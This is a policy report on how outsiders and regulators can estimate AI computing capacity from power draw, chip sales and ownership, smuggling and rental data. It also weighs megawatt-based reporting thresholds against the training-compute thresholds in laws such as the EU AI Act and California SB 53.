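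A foreign state can use satellites without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that drones and aircraft need access to the airspace, while electricity monitoring needs help from the utility. Sensors that detect noise or vibration have to be close to the building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. Intercepted internet traffic may reveal little, because the chips in a single cluster exchange their updates on an internal network. Training across several sites would send some of those updates outside that network, where they might be easier to detect.

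Outsiders can estimate a data centre's power from abroad using open sources. For the Horinger site, Epoch AI used satellite images, its cooling model, company disclosures and information about available chips. A local government notice also helped it estimate when the next building would open. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power by about 8%, from 184 to 170 MW. A local utility could have compared both figures with its meter readings.

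## Counting chips by shipments and ownership

Outside observers have found the sites that hold a little under half of the world's AI computing power. The chips are easier to count, because a handful of companies design almost all of them and most of those companies publish accounts. Epoch AI tracks six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese firm. It thinks other designers' chips provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

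With a full list of chips, an analyst could add up their peak speeds without the assumptions about overheads and chip types that a power estimate needs. But hardly anyone outside the companies has such a list. Most public totals are based on financial figures, and converting those into chip counts also requires guessing the chip types.

### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, the calculation is:

number of chips = revenue from AI chips × one type's share of that revenue ÷ its average price

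Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products every quarter. This revenue came to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI splits it among chip types using Nvidia's comments on its earnings, and takes chip prices from analysts and the press.

The chip count depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI's split gives about $126 billion for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers outside China for $100 billion. He also gave a figure of 6 million for Blackwell, the next generation, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so the number of chips is 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives totals of 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

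Those errors are small, but the Hopper figure isn't a fully independent test. According to its changelog, Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly after fixing a bug, because the model was estimating more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed.

Google's chips are harder to count because Google buys them from its design partner, Broadcom, at prices neither company publishes. Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds a profit margin of about 60%, which gives around $12,000 for a TPUv7. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same spending bought 50% more chips.

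The mix of chip types can matter more than the price. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than it had assumed. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% but its estimate of their computing capacity by 36%.

Estimating a company's chips from its known data centres can produce large errors. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but a month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI had placed about 1 million chips at two large sites and guessed what share of the fleet those sites held. The figure for the two sites is well below Amazon's total, so most of the error probably came from the guess about the rest of the fleet.

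Analysts can also check estimates of chip sales against the supply of components. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of three scarce inputs: advanced processor silicon, memory, and the packaging that joins them into a finished chip. A sales estimate is too high if it would require more of these than suppliers could have produced. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that the database's component figures are calculated from chip estimates, so they can test those estimates only when compared with separate supply figures.

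For Huawei's 2026 production, Epoch AI started from memory. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei struggles to obtain.

| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, slower memory | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's plans. But the largest entry also comes from a press report of the company's plans, so half of the estimate isn't really an independent check on the *Journal*'s report.

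### The newest totals

Epoch AI estimates that the six designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in that year. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how much computing observers had located using a figure of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", which is therefore almost certainly in H100-equivalents. The distinction between chips and H100-equivalents is becoming more important, as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the capacity of 23 million H100s.

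Nvidia would then add more computing capacity in one year than all six companies had sold up to the end of 2025. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped around 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

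Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of these estimates a 90% interval from about two thirds to one and a half times the central figure. Its interval for Huawei in 2025 is narrower, at 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. This looks too narrow, since published estimates of how many chips Huawei made that year range from 200,000 to about 800,000. The lowest estimate comes from the US Commerce Department and may cover only chips made entirely in China.

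To assign the chips to owners, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statement that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from a few very large customers. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against their spending on equipment. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* concludes that Google owns the most, around 25% of all the computing power sold since 2022. It estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together own about two thirds, up from 60% at the start of 2024.

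Epoch AI can't individually list the owners of the remaining quarter or so of computing power from Nvidia chips. They include dozens of smaller cloud firms and projects backed by national governments.

If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, most of its customers also own more than estimated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore warns that an overlap between two owners' intervals doesn't necessarily mean that the company with the lower estimate could own more than the other.

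OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all of their chips, so an ownership table lists those chips under the companies they rent from. This is starting to change, as Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs. Epoch AI calculates that the gigawatt of capacity planned for 2026 would amount to about 600,000 chips.

### Delivered chips and working chips

A chip maker books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. Someone then has to build the server, ship it to a data centre, install it and connect it to power, so sales totals include some chips that are not yet running.

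The share of sold chips that are running depends on how fast sales are growing. If the total stock grows 2.5-fold a year and chips take three months to start running, only about 80% of those sold are in use. With a five-week delay, the share would be 92%. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave, a large cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, took about a quarter to get new chips running in early 2025 but only five weeks by the end of the year, because leaving expensive chips idle had become too costly.

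CoreWeave is also an example of how much computing capacity can sit waiting for power. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, the company had 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation and 852,000 in total, so about 8% was waiting. Epoch AI describes the waiting stock as 79,000 GPUs but probably means H100-equivalents, because its assumptions about CoreWeave's next quarter imply about 70 MW of equipment in storage, enough for only about 31,000 of the newest chips.

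These totals exclude chips Nvidia hasn't delivered. Its inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of recent quarterly sales.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, so old chips stay in the total after they stop working. It thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years. At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than three years old would make up only 6% of all the computing ever sold. Even if every chip failed after exactly three years, the error would be smaller than the one from a three-month installation delay.

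### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling doesn't change the world total, but it causes some chips to be counted in the wrong country. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, and smugglers route them through server makers and small cloud firms in other parts of Asia. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China this way in 2024 and 2025. Its central estimate of China's legal Nvidia purchases since 2022 is 400,000.

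The range is wide because the evidence consists of cases that happened to come to light. The cases in one of Epoch AI's tables add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these chips may appear twice, once when they leave their official buyer and again when a dealer sells them in China.

An earlier study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave an even less certain estimate for 2024, with a median of 140,000 chips and a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000.

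A single prosecution can change an estimate of chip smuggling. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, used a simulation to estimate that 240,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025. ChinaTalk raised the estimate to 312,000 after prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending Nvidia servers worth up to $2.5 billion to China.

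Customs records miss smuggled chips and are unreliable even for legal trade. In 2023 the United States reported importing $40 billion of chips of all kinds. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out that these imports and domestic production together account for only half of what the country uses. Many of the missing chips presumably arrive inside finished products. Epoch AI has nevertheless used customs and production records to estimate that 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

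A Chinese company can also rent chips that never enter China. ChinaTalk's largest example is a site in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Customs records would correctly place those chips in Malaysia and an ownership table would correctly list them under Oracle, but neither would show that ByteDance uses them.

A developer in Beijing can start a training run in Johor without taking part in every step, so the delay in sending signals from China is not a convincing reason to doubt that Chinese companies can train large models on rented chips abroad. ChinaTalk gave that reason, but one of its readers raised the same objection and suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

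### How much computing does China have?

ChinaTalk added up four sources, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

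The range for the total comes from adding the four low ends and the four high ends separately, which is right only if all four errors go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4.0 million.

A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much computing China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared their estimates only after finishing them. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

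Official Chinese totals don't help much. Another reader pointed ChinaTalk to a government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1,590,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) at the end of 2025. The figure as quoted doesn't specify a number format. It would equal 1.6 million H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 in 8-bit. The 16-bit reading fits better with ChinaTalk's total, which is about 1.8 million without the chips rented abroad. The government figure may or may not include smuggled chips.

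Production estimates can disagree because they count different things. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined a US rule that could allow up to a million chips into China, mostly Nvidia H200s. IFP put their combined computing power at about four times what China could make domestically in the same year. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so China's own output would be about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is 880,000.

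Foreign memory probably explains most of the difference. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's, or 230,000 H100-equivalents, if it used only Chinese-made HBM. The lower figures are for what China could make without foreign parts, and the higher one is for what Huawei will probably ship.

Even if the number of Chinese chips were known exactly, their speed would still be uncertain. Published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. There is no published 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is double the 16-bit speed.

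Some of the chips may also be idle. Cambricon made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436, leaving 8% unsold. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, but acknowledges this may be wrong. Smuggled chips may be harder to keep running in large clusters, because Nvidia won't service them.

Lists of known clusters leave out much of China's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the verified Chinese systems in its charts of AI computing as a lower bound. Its figures are based on Epoch AI's data, so they aren't independent confirmation of Epoch AI's own.

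### Using chips and power together

A complete chip count sets an upper limit on the computing a company could do, and power draw shows how much equipment is switched on. A company that owned GB200 servers equivalent to a million H100s would need about 830 MW of IT power to run them all. If its known sites have only 400 MW, about half the chips are in storage, at sites nobody has found, or in someone else's building. If its sites have 1,200 MW, the chip records are incomplete, or some of that power runs other equipment.

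Combining the two indicators makes an estimate more accurate only where their errors are independent.

| Source of error | Affects chip counts | Affects power estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chip prices | Yes | Hardly |
| Delivery delays and idle chips | Yes | No |
| Undiscovered sites | No | Yes |
| Cooling and server overheads | No | Yes |
| Mix of chip types | Yes | Yes |
| Peak speed of each chip | Yes | Yes |
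| Who rents the chips | Yes | Yes |
| Utilisation and length of the run | Yes | Yes |

Epoch AI's usual interval for chip sales is a factor of 1.5 either way at 90% confidence. Its factor of 1.4 for IT power, at 80% confidence, equals about 1.54 at 90%. If an analyst had both estimates for the same company and their errors were independent, a weighted average would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.34 at 90% confidence. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be 1.44. Neither figure covers the last two rows of the table, so averaging improves the estimate of a company's capacity but not of the size of a training run.

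Chip counts and power estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI's count for xAI, about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, came mainly from studying the company's data centres, so an estimate of their power draw would be a poor check on it.

In 2024 CoreWeave disclosed how many chips and megawatts it had added, which works out at 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI's standard factors predict 1,454 watts for an H100, an error of about 1%. In 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power, so Epoch AI estimated the new chips from the megawatts. It then checked its total of 781,000 H100-equivalents by multiplying CoreWeave's 850 MW by the computing power per megawatt at Stargate Abilene, which gave 734,000. This check is circular because both figures depend on the same 850 MW, so their agreement mostly tests the mix of chips. CoreWeave's revenue is better evidence, since Epoch AI's chip count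 implied rental income of $4.93 billion in 2025 and the company reported $5.1 billion.

### Registries and location checks

A registry would replace these estimates with a list of chips and their owners. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and later owners would report when they sold or moved it. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) offers draft text for an "AI chip notification requirement" in US export rules, which would be a step toward such a registry. It argues that existing law makes detailed data on smuggling hard to collect.

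An inspector could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner had secretly sold 1% of its chips, an inspector who asked to see 300 of them, chosen at random by serial number, would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. The owner would have to produce the chips quickly, before it could borrow or move any.

A location check could do part of this remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that its owner can't copy. At the speed of signals in fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 km away. The owner can't make the chip seem closer by speeding up the signal. A late reply is ambiguous, because it could come from a chip in another country, a slow network or a deliberate delay by the owner.

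Neither method shows who rents a chip. ChinaTalk calls for cloud companies to identify their customers the way banks do, a rule the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. It also calls for the US government to find out who is using rented chips in Southeast Asia.

One objection is the work involved in registration, though this is manageable for new chips. If all 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026 went into 72-chip racks, there would be about 82,000 racks to register. Following them through resale would be more work, particularly among the dozens of small cloud firms that Epoch AI can't list.

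Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their computing serves China-based companies, and none would say. A registry would hold that kind of information about every large owner, and a leak would show competitors and foreign governments where the chips are. ChinaTalk acknowledges that any reporting scheme would have to protect customers' privacy and limit the cloud companies' liability.

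Chips already sold are the hardest to bring into a registry. If a registry started in January 2027, more than 40 million H100-equivalents would already have been sold, counting Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia. If the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, those older chips would fall to 40% of it after one year and 16% after two, but they would still be usable. One per cent of them would be over 400,000 H100-equivalents, about 40% of the capacity of Stargate Abilene. Most legitimate owners would probably register their old chips if the law required it, but holders of smuggled chips would have a strong incentive not to.

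## Reporting thresholds in operations, clusters or megawatts

A chip registry would list who owns computing equipment, but a law must also specify who has duties under it. Most laws on advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. Other rules apply to clusters above a certain speed or sites above a certain power, both of which outsiders can estimate more easily than the number of operations used in training.

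| Rule | Threshold | Who has to report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Model's provider | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations of training compute | Model's developer | Enacted in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations of training compute | Model's developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
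| US Executive Order 14110 | Cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second | Company that has the cluster | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU data-centre reporting | 500 kilowatts of installed IT power | Data centre's operator | In force, with yearly reports |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW of demand at one site | Electricity customer | Law since June 2025 |

### The rules and their status

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, is above $500 million, a figure a regulator can check without estimating compute.

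The New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act sets its threshold at the same number of operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and a set of amendments in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the act with California's law and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. Illinois SB 315 also sets its threshold in training compute.

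Counting later changes to a model makes these laws harder for outsiders to apply. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) cites measurements for the language model Bloomz-7B, whose main training used 51,686 kilowatt-hours and whose fine-tuning added 7,571, or 15%. If operations rose in the same proportion, a developer whose main run used 9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the 10²⁶ line during fine-tuning, possibly months later and at another site.

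The US government's only cluster threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. Companies had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, as well as training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports and let the department ask follow-up questions. The department hadn't adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

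Power-based reporting rules exist for energy policy and grid planning. European data-centre operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power report their energy use and PUE to an EU database, which publishes only combined figures. Texas wants to know which large customers will connect to its grid and how they will behave in an emergency. Neither the EU nor Texas asks these operators how many computing operations they perform.

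The United States has no comparable federal requirement. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no binding federal energy standards written for private data centres. The Clean Cloud Act of 2025, a Senate bill, would let the Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Information Administration (EIA) collect figures on data centres' annual electricity use, but it had only reached committee.

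In an earlier pilot survey, the EIA contacted 50 facilities and got nine responses. A new voluntary pilot covers 196 operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. Maksimov writes in *Information Is Power*, a 2026 paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the agency plans a second survey and eventually a mandatory national one, but that no law or formal rulemaking yet commits it to do so.

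### Compute from hardware, energy from compute

European developers can calculate training compute from chip use or from the model's design, but they must also document the model's energy consumption. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that a developer who doesn't know the energy consumption may base the figure on the computing resources used.

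If a developer can calculate its energy use from its declared compute, the energy figure is useless as a check on the compute figure. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but declares 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Energy calculated from the declared compute will agree with the false declaration. A regulator could catch the error only with energy readings from a meter.

Erben and colleagues propose such a check, in which the regulator would use the energy consumed during training to infer how many hours the chips ran, then compare the result with the developer's two calculations. They note that the energy data would have to be detailed enough, and it isn't clear that it will be. The Bundesnetzagentur says the technical standards for documenting energy use are still missing. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the European Commission has consulted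 companies on how to measure energy in training and inference. The Commission may also introduce an energy label for AI.

Even a perfect electricity meter could not separate the compute that the law counts from the compute it leaves out. The European Commission includes the compute used to generate private training data, even if the developer discards most of it, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. The Commission excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments, auxiliary models that score answers, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to teach a smaller one. This excluded work also uses electricity, often in the same building.

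The Commission also leaves out the operations that chips perform when they recalculate intermediate results to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. The chips would then perform a third more operations than the law counts, which alone exceeds the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows developers.

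### Thresholds in megawatts

The next table converts the legal thresholds into IT power for training runs that last 90 days and reach 40% of peak speed. The chip specifications and overheads are the same as before.

| Threshold | H100s, 16-bit | H100s, 8-bit | GB200 servers, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.7 MW | 2.4 MW | 1.3 MW |
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 47 MW | 24 MW | 13 MW |
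| Cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 147 MW | 73 MW | 42 MW |

To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a cluster must average 1.29 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, that requires a peak of 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 32,500 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. Each H100 needs 1,453.5 watts of IT power, for a total of 47 MW.

The cluster threshold is simpler to convert because it depends on peak speed, not on utilisation or the length of the run. About 101,000 H100s reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits. But the executive order didn't specify a number format or say whether to count the extra speed from sparsity. At the highest speed on Nvidia's product page, 25,000 H100s and 37 MW would have been enough to reach the threshold, a quarter of the 16-bit figures. The Commerce Department's proposed rule excluded sparsity but still didn't specify the format.

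The same method shows how much computing fits under the two power thresholds.

| Power threshold | IT power | Operations in 90 days, H100s at 16-bit | Operations in 90 days, GB200s at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 500 kilowatts | 0.5 MW | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Texas, 75 MW | 54 MW, at a peak PUE of 1.4 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |

A data centre just large enough for the European energy register would need about eight months to perform 10²⁵ operations on GB200s, and more than two years on H100s. Almost any data centre in the EU that could train a model covered by the AI Act therefore already reports its energy use. However, the act also covers models trained elsewhere and sold in the EU, and the register does not include the data centres that trained them. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

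Texas's 75 MW threshold happens to be close to California's if the site has H100s. The gap would soon widen, because 75 MW supports four times as many operations with GB200s in 8-bit arithmetic.

The length of the run matters just as much. On H100s at 16 bits, a developer could perform 10²⁶ operations in 30 days with 142 MW or in 180 days with 24 MW. Both runs would use about 102 gigawatt-hours of IT energy at the equipment's rated power, so an energy threshold would treat them alike. The energy needed would still depend on the equipment, since GB200s could do the same work at 8 bits with 29 gigawatt-hours.

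### One range for all the errors

An outsider has to estimate several of these inputs at once. The table lists ranges for a site whose IT power is estimated from satellite images and where one training run dominates. The utilisation range is wider than Epoch AI's usual 30% to 50% because it allows for time lost to failures and includes the lowest result among the published runs examined earlier. The range for run length comes from Erben and colleagues, who say training typically takes two to six months.

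| Input | Range | High value ÷ low value |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.4 times too low to 1.4 times too high | 2.0 |
| Overhead for storage and networking | 1.00 to 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Chip type | H100 or B200 | 1.76 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2 |
| Utilisation, with lost time | 20% to 50% | 2.5 |
| Share of the site in the run | One third to all | 3 |
| Length of the run | Two to six months | 3 |

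If every error went in the same direction, which is very unlikely, the highest estimate would be about 210 times the lowest. Treating the errors as independent and adding the squares of their logarithms gives a range of about a factor of three either way. This method is rough because some rows are measured ranges and others are choices between two possibilities, but a slightly more careful calculation gives nearly the same answer.

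With every input at the middle of its range, 48 MW of IT power corresponds to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the California threshold. That estimate could be off by a factor of three either way, so an outsider could say little about whether a run at a site between about 16 and 140 MW crossed the threshold. The largest run at a site below 16 MW probably stayed under it, and a run that used at least a third of a site above 140 MW probably crossed it.

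For the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the uncertain band is only 1.6 to 14 MW, and most of it lies below the 10 MW or so at which satellites can reliably find data centres. There is therefore little doubt that a dominant training run at nearly every AI site known to outsiders would pass the threshold. It is less certain whether such a run took place. A site used only to answer customers' questions performs no training operations, and the factor-of-three margin does not account for that possibility.

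Power is a much better guide to a cluster threshold. The first four rows of the table determine peak speed, and together they make the estimate uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 either way. That factor would fall to 1.6 if the law specified the number format. A threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be hard to apply from outside only at sites between about 44 and 140 MW, and dozens of known sites are larger. But a regulator would learn from a cluster rule only that a company *could* train a large model.

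### Sites it would catch and runs it would miss

A government could replace the 10²⁶ threshold with a rule covering any site with at least 50 MW of IT power, approximately what the run would need on H100s. The rule would also cover many sites that do no frontier training, including cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters and chip factories. The government could limit the rule to data centres, but it would then have to find out what was inside each building.

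Inference sites are harder to exempt because they use the same chips, and nobody knows how many there would be. The European Environment Agency puts inference at 80% to 90% of all AI computing, according to Enlit World, an energy trade publication. Epoch AI and EPRI estimated that inference uses a third of AI power. If the agency is right, most of the megawatts above the threshold would not be used for training. On Epoch AI's figures, another third would go to experiments, many of them too small to count.

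The rule would also miss runs that a compute threshold covers. Each of the following performs 10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak speed.

| Training run | IT power at each site |
|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit, 180 days | 24 MW |
| GB200s, 8-bit, 90 days | 13 MW |
| GB200s, 8-bit, 180 days | 6.7 MW |
| H100s, 16-bit, 90 days, divided among ten sites | 4.7 MW |

None of these comes close to 50 MW. A developer could fall below the threshold by buying new chips, without intending to avoid the law. A developer that did want to avoid it could train for longer or divide the run, though training would then be somewhat slower and less efficient.

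Lowering the threshold to 5 MW would cover every run except the divided one, but it would also cover many ordinary data centres. Outsiders cannot reliably find sites that small, so operators would have to declare themselves, and the rule would lose the main advantage of using power.

### How fast the threshold would have to move

A power threshold goes out of date as chips improve. If the energy efficiency of leading chips keeps rising 40% a year, the power needed for a given number of operations falls by 29% a year. The 47 MW needed for 10²⁶ operations on H100s would fall to 24 MW after two years and 9 MW after five. If efficiency rises at the slower 30% a year that fits Nvidia's main chips, the figure after five years would be about 13 MW. The equivalent threshold for GB200s in 8-bit arithmetic starts at 13 MW and would fall to 10 MW in about a year.

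But instead of fixing the number of operations, a government may prefer to track a given level of capability, which takes fewer operations to reach each year, or the most advanced models, which take more. Whether a power threshold should rise or fall depends on that choice.

| What the threshold should follow | Yearly change in operations | Yearly change in power | 47 MW after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
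| A fixed number of operations | None | Falls by 29% | 24 MW |
| A fixed level of capability | Falls threefold | Falls 4.2-fold | 3 MW |
| The largest training runs | Rises 4.5-fold | Rises 2.2-fold | 230 MW |

The last row uses the growth that Epoch AI and EPRI found in the power draw of the largest training runs. That growth also reflects longer runs, whereas the other two rows hold run length constant.

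A power threshold works best when it follows the frontier, because it then rises into the range where sites are easy to find. Erben and colleagues also recommend following the frontier for compute thresholds. They would raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because 10²⁵ already covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They suggest it could then stay at about a tenth of the largest known training run. A power threshold works least well for tracking a fixed capability, because it would drop below 10 MW in little more than a year.

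By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. According to AGORA's text, the department must consider how simple the definition is, whether developers can tell in advance that it covers them, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. Power draw does well on all three. But the definition is also supposed to apply to models at the frontier, and a site's power draw doesn't show which models developers trained there.

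### Trigger, cue or check

A government could use power in its rules in three ways, which differ in what happens when the estimate is wrong.

Power would carry the most weight if it were the legal trigger, so that every operator above a certain number of megawatts owed the duties that now fall on developers of frontier models. A government could enforce this from utility contracts and meter readings, without trusting a developer's calculations, and could act while a site was still under construction. But every false positive would impose real costs on a company that had trained nothing.

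A threshold set in megawatts also tends to apply to the wrong company, because the company that runs a site is often not the one that trains models there. Texas can reasonably expect whoever connects the Abilene site to the grid to answer questions about the site's generators, but not to test OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities or write OpenAI's safety framework.

Using power only to decide which operators must answer questions would avoid most of these problems. Above a certain power, an operator would have to answer a few questions about its largest customers, the chips they use, and the longest jobs that run on many chips at once. An operator of an inference site would report no such jobs, and a smelter would report no AI chips. The duties for frontier models would still depend on training compute.

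The cue would need a fairly low threshold, but the number of sites is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, so a single country would have at most a few hundred forms to read. The answers would also fill the largest gaps in the compute estimate. Erben and colleagues want developers who notify the Commission to give the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the training time and the model's basic design. These details would replace most of the guesses in the error table with statements that the regulator could later check.

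A regulator who had followed new grid connections would also know which sites to ask about by the time a developer gave notice of a training run. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give this notice when they commit computers to the run, a few weeks at most before training starts. Developers plan the infrastructure 3 to 12 months ahead, when they have only a rough idea of the model.

A power threshold used as a cue to question operators would miss runs at sites below it, and operators could lie. It would work best against a developer who didn't realise a rule applied or hoped nobody would ask. If a run were split between sites, the regulator could ask each operator about its customers and notice the same name at several sites.

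The remaining option is to use electricity to check the reports that developers already send. This requires metered energy for the declared run, not just the site's total. If the chip type and number format are also known, the main sources of error left are utilisation, the equipment outside the servers, and the gap between rated and actual power. Together they make the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of about 1.65 in either direction.

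For example, suppose a developer declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s with 16-bit arithmetic, and the run's metered IT energy is 30 gigawatt-hours. At the standard assumptions, that corresponds to 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3.7 times the declared figure. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as frequent failures or very low utilisation, but the regulator would have good reason to ask for it. At 12 gigawatt-hours, the estimate would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is over the threshold, but the difference from the declared figure is well within the estimate's error.

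The check can therefore expose a developer who reports less than about half of a run, but it can't settle cases near the reporting threshold. Erben and colleagues require a much larger discrepancy when they compare calculations from hardware with calculations from model size. The two can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest, and they would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation. A metered figure would justify questions at a smaller difference, though probably not a fine.

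If the regulator has only the site's total energy use, the check is mostly limited to detecting overstated compute. A total too low for the reported compute would prove that the developer had overstated it, but few developers have any reason to do so. A higher total than expected wouldn't prove that the developer had understated its compute, because the rest of the energy could have gone to experiments or customers. Maksimov adds that large customers can shift work between sites as electricity prices change, so even a sudden rise at one site may not be new work.

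Using power as a cue seems the best of these options given the information governments have now. Its errors are easy to correct, and it doesn't require agreement on how many operations a megawatt represents. The check would be a useful addition once developers measure the energy their training runs use. Legislators should be wary of making power the trigger.

### Reporting training and inference separately

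Maksimov wants Congress to make the EIA's survey mandatory and require AI data centres to report the energy used for training and inference separately. Her concern is the grid, which needs different reserves for the rapid power swings of training and the daily rhythm of inference. Separate figures could also let researchers see how much of a company's energy goes to training and look for savings there, such as by limiting chip power during a run.

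The same figures would help with compute thresholds. The two largest errors in the combined range come from an outsider's estimates of the share of a site used for training and the length of the run. If operators reported the energy of each large run, both errors would disappear and the range would narrow from a factor of three to about two. An annual total for training would help less, because it would combine experiments with the final runs of several models, but it would still identify the sites that do no training, which are the main false positives of a power threshold.

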